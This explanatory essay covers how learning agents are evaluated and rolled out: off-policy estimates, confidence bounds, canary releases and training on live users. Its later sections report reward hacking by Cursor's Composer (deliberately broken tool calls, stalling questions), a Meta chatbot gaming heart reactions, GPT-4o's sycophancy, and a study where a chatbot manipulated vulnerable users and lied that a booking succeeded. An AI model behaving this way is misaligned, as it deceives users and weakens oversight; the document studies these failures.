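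Engineers also need to know μ, the old policy's probability of choosing each action. Sometimes they can read it from the policy's code or estimate it from the records. Dalal and colleagues point out that people or complicated software have usually run such systems, and nobody can write down the probabilities behind their decisions. This is one reason their safety layer learns only how each action changes the next sensor reading, which doesn't require μ.

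### A blocked action leaves no records

A guardrail that always blocks an action sets μ to zero for that action, so, as with an overly strict mask, nobody can tell from the records whether the block was needed. If engineers forbid restarts during business hours for fear of disrupting customers, a year of records will look the same whether the rule prevented a disaster every week or never prevented one.

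A limit on a setting has the same effect. If a policy never waits more than three minutes for a machine, its records can't be used to judge a policy that waits four. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on the Azure decision, measured the resulting error. The researchers had two months of data from a period when Azure always waited ten minutes, so they knew the recovery time of every machine that recovered within ten minutes. They then hid the results that a more optimised policy would not have observed. The estimated cost of a candidate policy was off by 9%, and no amount of extra data of the same kind removed the error. The candidate looked worse than it was, so the team might have rejected a good policy.

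The usual remedy is to randomise a small share of decisions among actions that engineers already judge safe, and to log the probability of each choice. At the time of the *Sayer* paper, Azure waited the full ten minutes in 35% of cases for this purpose. Ten minutes was safe because it was the old default.

Lécuyer and colleagues found a way to reduce randomisation. If a policy is set to wait ten minutes for a machine and it recovers after six, engineers know what would have happened with a wait of three minutes or eight. They can therefore work out the result of every other wait from the longest one. Picking evenly among ten waits in 10% of cases gives each wait only a 1% chance from exploration, so a record can have a weight of up to 100. Choosing the longest wait in all of those cases limits the weight to 10.

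In simulations based on Azure's records, this exploration added little downtime at first. A policy trained on complete data reduced downtime by 26.5% compared with always waiting ten minutes, and the same policy with 10% exploration reduced it by 25%. Exploration helped once the researchers retrained each policy on the data it had collected. With exploration and correct weights, the retrained policy reduced downtime by 14.7% in the next period. A policy that had neither explored nor corrected for the missing results was only slightly better than the old default.

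Randomising among safe actions still provides no direct evidence about a blocked one. If the engineers want to know whether daytime restarts are harmful, they need a staging environment, a good simulator or a deliberate, supervised test. They can at least log every action the guardrail blocks, to see how often it intervenes and so how much they might be losing if a rule is unnecessary.

### Releasing a policy only if a lower bound passes

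An estimate of 0.70 against 0.604 isn't enough to justify a release if it depends on four lucky restarts. Thomas and colleagues therefore calculate a lower confidence bound, which the new policy's true expected return exceeds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The new policy goes live only if this bound is higher than the old policy's performance.

Their method covers sequences of decisions. The weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights of its steps:

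weight = π(a_1|x_1)/μ(a_1|x_1) × π(a_2|x_2)/μ(a_2|x_2) × …

These products can be enormous. In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, with 20 decisions per attempt, a single weighted return could in theory reach about 2.5 billion. Across 100,000 attempts, the largest was about 316 and the average was 0.191. A standard bound that allows for the largest possible value put the true return only above −5,831,000, which is useless because returns lie between 0 and 1.

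Thomas and colleagues got a useful bound by capping the weighted returns. Any return above the cap counts as equal to the cap. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound, which came to 0.154.

Another test of the method used a simulator of online advertising, fitted to data from a large company's website. Visitors clicked an average of 0.0765 adverts per 20 decisions under the old policy and 0.086 under the new one. The method needed 2 million recorded sequences to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and even then its lower bound on the new policy's average was only 0.077. With 5 million sequences, the bound rose to 0.0803. The site could collect that much data in weeks because it had hundreds of thousands of visitors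 a day, but a company that runs one cooling plant could not.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same researchers, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, turns the bound into a general procedure for improving a policy. The user sets a minimum performance and a confidence level, 1 − δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. That probability applies to one release, so the risk adds up if a company keeps releasing new policies. The minimum also applies only to average return, so a policy can meet it and still cause a rare disaster, as it can with a limit on average cost.

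### Keeping the old behaviour where records are thin

A new policy doesn't have to differ from the old one everywhere. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability all goes to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated return. With a threshold of 20, one state might look like this:

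| Action | Old probability | Records | Estimated return | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 60 | 7 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.15 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 0.05 |

Action D looks best, but it has only ten records, so the new policy uses it exactly as often as the old policy did. An ordinary learning algorithm would choose D every time. An action the old policy never took has no records and keeps a probability of zero, so this method never tries a blocked action.

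Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent with four moves has to reach a corner. They generated a new dataset and trained new policies 100,000 times, then looked at the worst 1% of results. An ordinary algorithm fairly often learned catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets, because a few actions that appeared only once or twice in the data had happened to turn out well. With a threshold of 20, the policies that copied the old behaviour were safe, and they performed almost as well as possible when the dataset was large.

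The paper also proves that the new policy will probably not be much worse than the old one, but the guarantee is very weak at practical thresholds. For the grid, with a threshold of 20 and 95% confidence, the theorem allows a loss of more than 100, although the highest possible return is 1. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem. They also show that the ordinary algorithm did better when the old policy was bad and the dataset was small, because copying the old policy was too cautious.

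### Releasing several policies that pass

Testing each new policy on the old policy's records favours policies that resemble the old one. Their weights stay close to 1, so their estimates are precise and their lower bounds are high. A very different policy may be better and still fail the test because its bound is too loose. The next set of records will then come from another policy close to the old one.

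The algorithm in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) explores by deploying every policy that passes a test. In each round, it trains several candidates on different samples from a fifth of the data and tests them on the other four fifths. Those that pass share the next round's decisions equally, and their combined records cover more of the possible behaviour than one policy's would. The agent therefore doesn't need to explore through random actions, which might be much worse.

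In a small grid world, this approach found and confirmed an optimal policy after an average of 16 rounds, compared with 22 when running one policy at a time. With 40 attempts per round, that saved about 240 attempts. It succeeded in all 50 runs, while the single-policy version failed in five. The share of policies that wrongly passed the test stayed well below the 5% limit.

This test is also weaker than the capped bound because it assumes that average returns follow a bell curve, which very uneven weights can violate. In two harder tasks, each candidate was a mixture that followed the old policy 90% of the time, because mixtures that relied less on the old policy needed many more rounds. "Safe" again refers only to average return, so every policy that passes still needs the same guardrails.

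### From offline training to live fine-tuning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on a fixed set of records. Its main difficulty is that a neural network also produces estimates for actions the records don't cover, and training favours whichever of those estimates are too high. Most methods counter this with pessimism. One common version replaces the predicted reward r̂ with r̂ − λu, where u measures how uncertain the prediction is and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. With λ at 1, an unfamiliar action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 6, so the agent will prefer a familiar action that scores 6.5. Pessimism keeps the agent close to what the records cover, which limits how much it can improve. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this dependence on data quality as the reason to fine-tune policies through further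 interaction.

Fine-tuning a policy after offline training can make it worse before it makes it better. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that one common fine-tuning method lowered performance in most of its simulated robot tasks. In a run of 1 million steps on a one-legged hopping robot, performance fell drastically at the start, then recovered and ended above the level reached by offline training. A million steps would take under three hours for a load balancer making 100 decisions a second, but nine and a half years for a cooling plant that acts every five minutes.

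*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts which kind of fine-tuning will work for a policy pretrained on recorded data by comparing the policy's performance with that of the data. Its predictions were right in 45 cases, and the results pointed the opposite way in only 3. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that no longer have the original records during fine-tuning. Many such agents keep training a part of themselves to imitate the behaviour in their data. When the only data is their own recent experience, this training quickly erases what they learned from the records and makes their actions less varied. Freezing that part improved three methods across seven groups of tasks.

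The right amount of pessimism also depends on whether the task changes after offline training. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the more pessimistic policies adapted better when the task stayed the same, and the more optimistic ones adapted better when its physics and rewards changed. The paper's solution is to train a range of policies offline and choose among them during fine-tuning. These benchmarks all use simulators, where a temporary drop in performance harms nobody. On a live system, engineers would want to keep the offline policy ready as a fallback.

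### Long sequences

Because the weights multiply, long sequences quickly become impossible to evaluate. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a sequence of 20 decisions has a weight of 2^20, or about a million. Nearly all the other sequences then have almost no effect on the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data these methods require grows exponentially with sequence length.

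It is tempting to weight each decision separately instead, but this assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next. Lecuyer and colleagues showed in the 2017 paper how badly that can fail. They collected records from a load balancer that sent requests at random to two servers, one of which was slower. Both servers slowed down as they got busier. The researchers then compared the estimated response times with those they measured when they actually ran each policy:

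| Policy | Estimate from records | Measured when run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 seconds | 0.44 seconds |
| Least busy server | 0.36 seconds | 0.38 seconds |
| Always the faster server | 0.31 seconds | 0.70 seconds |

The policy with the best estimate sent all traffic to the faster server, and it was by far the worst in practice because it overloaded that server. In the records, the faster server was always quick because it had only handled about half the traffic. The records came from a random policy, which almost never picks the same server 20 times in a row (the chance is about one in a million), so they contained almost nothing about what would happen if one server received every request.

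Lecuyer and colleagues suggest improving the logs by randomising the share of traffic that each server gets over a longer period, which would produce records of one server under heavy load. Statisticians can also combine the weights with a model that predicts rewards, an approach called doubly robust estimation. Thomas and Brunskill extended this approach in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and often reduced the mean squared error by orders of magnitude. But a model can't reliably predict an overload if neither the records nor its designers' knowledge covers one.

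### Hidden causes and changed conditions

The estimate is also wrong if the old decisions depended on something unrecorded that affects the outcome. Suppose half of all unresponsive servers have a failing disk. Staff can hear the disk, so they restart 90% of those servers and only 10% of the others. A restart works on 20% of servers with a failing disk and on 90% of the rest. If the new policy restarted every server, 55% would recover. But most of the recorded restarts were on servers with failing disks, so only 27% of the recorded restarts worked. If the log doesn't mention the disks, every server appears to have had a 50% chance of being restarted, so the weights are all equal and the estimate is 27%. Collecting more records wouldn't correct this error, but it would make engineers more confident in the estimate.

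If the log included the disks, the weights would correct the problem. Randomising in software also avoids it, because a random number generator's choices don't depend on how the disk sounds. This is a good reason to log deliberate randomisation even when people have already made years of varied decisions.

Records can also become outdated when the system changes. In the Azure simulations, the policy that had reduced downtime by 26.5% reduced it by only 8.6% in the next period, after a major software upgrade. Retraining it on complete data from the more recent period, before the upgrade, would have raised this to 15.5%. A confidence bound doesn't account for such changes, because it assumes the new policy will face the same conditions as the old one. Engineers can favour recent records, but then they have less data, and they have no records of the upgraded system until some policy has run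 on it.

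## Learning on live traffic in small, reversible steps

Logs and simulators lack some information, such as how real users will react to something new. An agent that learns on live traffic gets this information directly.

The case for live learning is strongest when mistakes do little harm. Suppose a coding tool offers a programmer a wrong completion in grey text. The programmer keeps typing, the text disappears, and the tool has a new example of what this person didn't want.

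Some mistakes will reach users despite testing. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for people who run large services, points out that tests probably don't cover every scenario. A company can therefore choose only whether a defect reaches everyone at once or a few people first. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model with frozen weights encounters a huge variety of real tasks but learns nothing from them.

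### From shadow running to full release

A careful release starts with shadow running. Software copies each live request to the new version, but users receive only the old version's replies. Engineers can then compare the two sets of replies and look for crashes, delays and strange answers. Google calls this traffic teeing and warns that the two versions can interfere with each other. If they share a cache, one version may find data that the other has just loaded, and so look faster than it is. Engineers also have to disconnect the shadow version from anything with outside effects, such as a payment system, so that it doesn't charge customers a second time.

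Shadow running can't show how users would respond, because they never see the new version's output. The next step is a canary release, in which a router sends a small share of live traffic to the new version (the canary) and the rest to the old one (the control). In Google's example, the canary gets 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests, so only 1% of all requests fail. This can easily go unnoticed among other errors, so engineers have to measure each version separately.

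Operators should also run both versions at the same time. If they replace the old version on Monday and compare the results with the weekend's, they can't separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the working week. The canary also has to run through busy hours, since many performance faults appear only under heavy load.

The comparison uses measurements that get worse when users are worse off, such as the number of failed requests or slow replies. Google recommends using perhaps a dozen at most. Processor use is a poor choice because it often changes without affecting users, and operators may start to ignore the check if it raises too many false alarms. A very small first canary can reveal obvious trouble such as crashes, and later, larger ones can test for subtler problems.

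Software such as Spinnaker, an open-source release system from Netflix and Google, can make the decision by comparing the two versions on each metric. It flags a difference only at 98% confidence, according to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*. It scores each group of metrics by the percentage that pass, then averages the group scores using weights that engineers can set. A high score promotes the canary, a marginal one sends the decision to a person, and a low one triggers a rollback, according to *Google taps Netflix for open source canary analysis*. Engineers can also mark a metric as critical, so that a serious failure on it sets the whole score to zero.

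A canary's settings strongly affect whether it catches rare harms. In one of Spinnaker's examples, replies are 23% slower, which exceeds the 20% limit, but the canary passes because the measurements vary too much. By default, the score leaves out metrics with no data, although the canary fails if half or more have none. A version that breaks its own error log could therefore lose a failing metric and score better. Another option removes extreme values, which may be the only sign of a disaster.

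Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases will prevent a quarter of its incidents. Waze's estimate is for ordinary software rather than learning agents.

Withdrawing a canary sends all traffic back to the old version at once. arc42's *Canary deployment* notes that full recovery also depends on the data the canary has written, which the old version may be unable to use. For an agent, that data can include altered customer records.

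A canary can also harm the control group. If the new version of a load balancer sends too many hedged requests, it slows down the servers that both versions use. Response times then get worse for both, and comparing them may show no difference. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well, such as a maximum response time for the whole service.

### Why a canary can miss a rare harm

Suppose a new version does some harm once in 10,000 requests, and the service gets a million requests a day. With 1% of traffic, the canary handles 10,000 requests and causes one harm a day on average. The chance that it causes none on a given day is

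(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

so engineers will see nothing wrong on more than a third of days. At full traffic, the same version does harm 100 times a day.

| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Expected harms a day | Chance of none in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 | Practically zero |

Running the 1% canary for three days cuts the chance of seeing nothing to 5%, in line with the rule of three.

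A single harm may not be enough to tell whether the canary is worse, because the old version may sometimes cause the same harm. If the old version causes it once in 100,000 requests, a canary that is no worse will still cause at least one harm on nearly 10% of days. Withdrawing the canary only after two harms in a day reduces these false alarms to about 0.5% of days, but it catches the bad version on only 26% of days. Withdrawing it after four harms in a week catches the bad version in 92% of weeks, with false alarms in 0.6%.

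An agent that learns continuously may not keep the same weights for a week. If a new version replaces the old one every five hours, a 1% canary handles about 2,080 requests in that time and has an 81% chance of causing no harm. Engineers can add up the harms over many versions, but that makes it harder to tell which update caused them.

### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor has trained two of its models on live traffic and published results for both. These results are the main evidence here that live learning can improve a product, but all the figures come from Cursor itself.

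The first model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Too many wrong suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

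0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does better to stay silent. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with the policy gradient. Like Composer, Tab needs data from its current version, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

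The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). The gain came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, the number of rejected suggestions fell by 28%. Jain doesn't give the old rate or a margin of error. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a programmer may accept code that later turns out to be wrong.

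### Training a coding agent on its users

Composer can do more damage than Tab because it edits files and runs commands. Cursor trains Composer on users' responses in the five-hour cycle described earlier. If a new version passes its tests, Cursor can release it through Auto, a setting that lets the company choose the model.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest but could matter a lot across millions of edits. However, Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error and doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Part of the reward depended on the agent's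 edits, so the first figure isn't an independent measure of code quality.

### Two reward hacks on live traffic

Live training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards. First, it learned to deliberately make a broken tool call, which the software couldn't carry out, when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls before training, so these failures brought no bad reward.

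Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call carries no penalty because the example never enters the training data. Updates therefore make honest attempts at hard tasks less likely without discouraging broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't report how the company noticed the problem.

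The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. A coding agent should ask a question when a request is unclear, but Composer learned to ask questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Because of a quirk in the reward, editing never became the better choice, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if training had continued. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

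Both hacks exploited a gap in what the reward counted. Mao and colleagues' load balancer would have had a similar incentive to trigger its fallback policy if they hadn't penalized it for doing so. An unscored outcome becomes attractive when the alternatives score badly, so engineers should decide in advance how to score abandoned tasks, refusals and missing measurements, and monitor how often each one happens.

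### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives an agent more ways to cheat, because every part of the system that collects and processes data can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulator, where an agent that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will react when it isn't, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, an agent that earns more of it is better by definition.

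The difficulty is that users can only expose cheating that they notice and dislike, and their dislike has to show up in something that engineers measure. In the second hack, the reward favoured the questions, so the warning came from Cursor's own count of edits. Engineers can keep similar counts in a simulator. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* says that training on large numbers of artificial coding tasks led to unexpected reward hacking, and the company found these cases with automated monitoring tools, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

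An experiment at Meta is a more direct test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one, so the researchers first trained a second model to predict which replies would. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction and gave each one at least a million live prompts:

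| Weight on predicted Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts therefore began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in reply after reply. The measure that Meta was optimising went up, so it didn't reveal the problem. Han and colleagues found it by reading conversations. A separate helpfulness score also fell, which was useful evidence because the score was trained on expert judgements rather than users' reactions.

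### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

For the update, OpenAI added an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

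OpenAI tested the finished version before release. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had won the live tests because users came back more often.

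OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Real users helped expose the fault, but only after a live test had given a misleading result and the release had reached everyone.

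A larger canary wouldn't have helped, because more data from users who enjoyed the flattery would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help, but how often people return is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and the flattering version did better on that too.

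OpenAI trained this model in a batch rather than continuously, then reviewed it and released it as a single update, so people had time to object. In a loop like Composer's, ratings of the flattering version could have gone into the next update within hours and made it even more flattering. The case shows that users can reward behaviour that harms them. Cursor's models don't necessarily have the same fault, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

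### When averages hide the people who are harmed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what repeated training on user ratings could lead to. The researchers simulated users with language models and trained a small chatbot for several rounds. In one setting, the simulated users talked about problems such as drug use, and some gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the habit. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

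A live test could easily miss this. Suppose satisfaction among the vulnerable 2% rises from 50% to 90% because the chatbot now tells them what they want to hear, while everyone else's stays the same. Average satisfaction then rises by 0.8 percentage points, which looks like a small improvement.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Ratings given right after the conversation don't reflect this lie, because users only discover it later, at the airport.

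The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped somewhat more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Vulnerable users were probably easier to recognise in the experiment than they are in reality, because the researchers had a language model write descriptions implying that these users were gullible or dependent. Even so, engineers have good reason to check the worst-affected groups separately and to include people who never leave ratings.

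### Conditions for learning on live users

These cases suggest four conditions for live learning. The operator should be able to notice mistakes quickly, be able to undo them, and expect each one to do little harm. The operator should also measure the reactions of the people who bear that harm.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | How soon is a mistake visible? | Harm from one mistake | Does the measure cover those affected? |
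|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Tab suggestion | Yes, by ignoring it | Seconds | A brief distraction | Mostly |
| A load balancer's timeout, in light traffic | Yes, once the queues clear | Seconds | A slow reply | Not the payroll on the same servers |
| A Composer edit | Usually, if the old code is saved | An hour for many complaints, weeks for some bugs | Minutes of work, or an outage | Not the programmer's own customers |
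| A chatbot's tone with distressed users | No | Weeks, or never | Possibly very serious | Poorly |
| Deleting production records | Only with a good backup | Often at once | Very large | Not the people in the records |

Tab meets the conditions best, but small harms still add up at its scale. If a bad version wasted a tenth of a second on each of 400 million daily requests, programmers would lose about 11,000 hours a day. This is a reason to start each new version on a small share of traffic, even when no single mistake matters.

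To undo an update, engineers have to keep the old weights and know which ones to go back to. If a new version goes out every five hours and they discover a harm after two weeks, they have 67 versions to search. They should also remove the bad version's data from later training, or the agent may learn the same behaviour again.

Even a company that watches its models closely may not detect problems quickly. Anthropic's Claude gave worse answers between early August and early September 2025 because of three infrastructure bugs. Many users complained, and the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The incident shows that a slight decline in a language model's answers can be hard to detect with ordinary monitoring, although live learning didn't cause these bugs.

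Detection may also get slower as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets a user's feedback within an hour, but they expect future agents to work in the background for several hours. The feedback would be clearer, because the user would be judging finished work, but the agent could take many more actions before anyone responded to the first.

### Users' consent

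Many people in a live test don't know that they are in one. For a routine software fix, a company can reasonably argue that the new version would reach them eventually, and that trying it on 1% of users first protects the other 99%. This argument is less convincing when the company exposes people to errors in order to train an agent, because later users may get most of the benefit. The company also can't tell people exactly what they are agreeing to, since it doesn't know what the agent will learn to do.

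OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it didn't announce the change in advance. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, and it planned to have volunteers try some versions before release. Volunteers have at least agreed to take part, but people who sign up to test a chatbot may be unusually enthusiastic or experienced, and a test on them could miss the users most at risk.

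Cursor's two posts explain how it learns from users but don't discuss how users can agree to this or decline. A programmer who leaves the choice of model to Cursor may not know that the agent has changed since the morning. A visible notice and a way to stay on a fixed version would give that programmer a choice, but Cursor would get less training data and a less representative sample.

Some of the people affected never signed up for the product, such as the programmer's customers, the staff waiting for their pay and the police officers who received Claude's invented tip. A company can't get their consent through its terms of service, so it has to keep the agent's experiments from reaching them.
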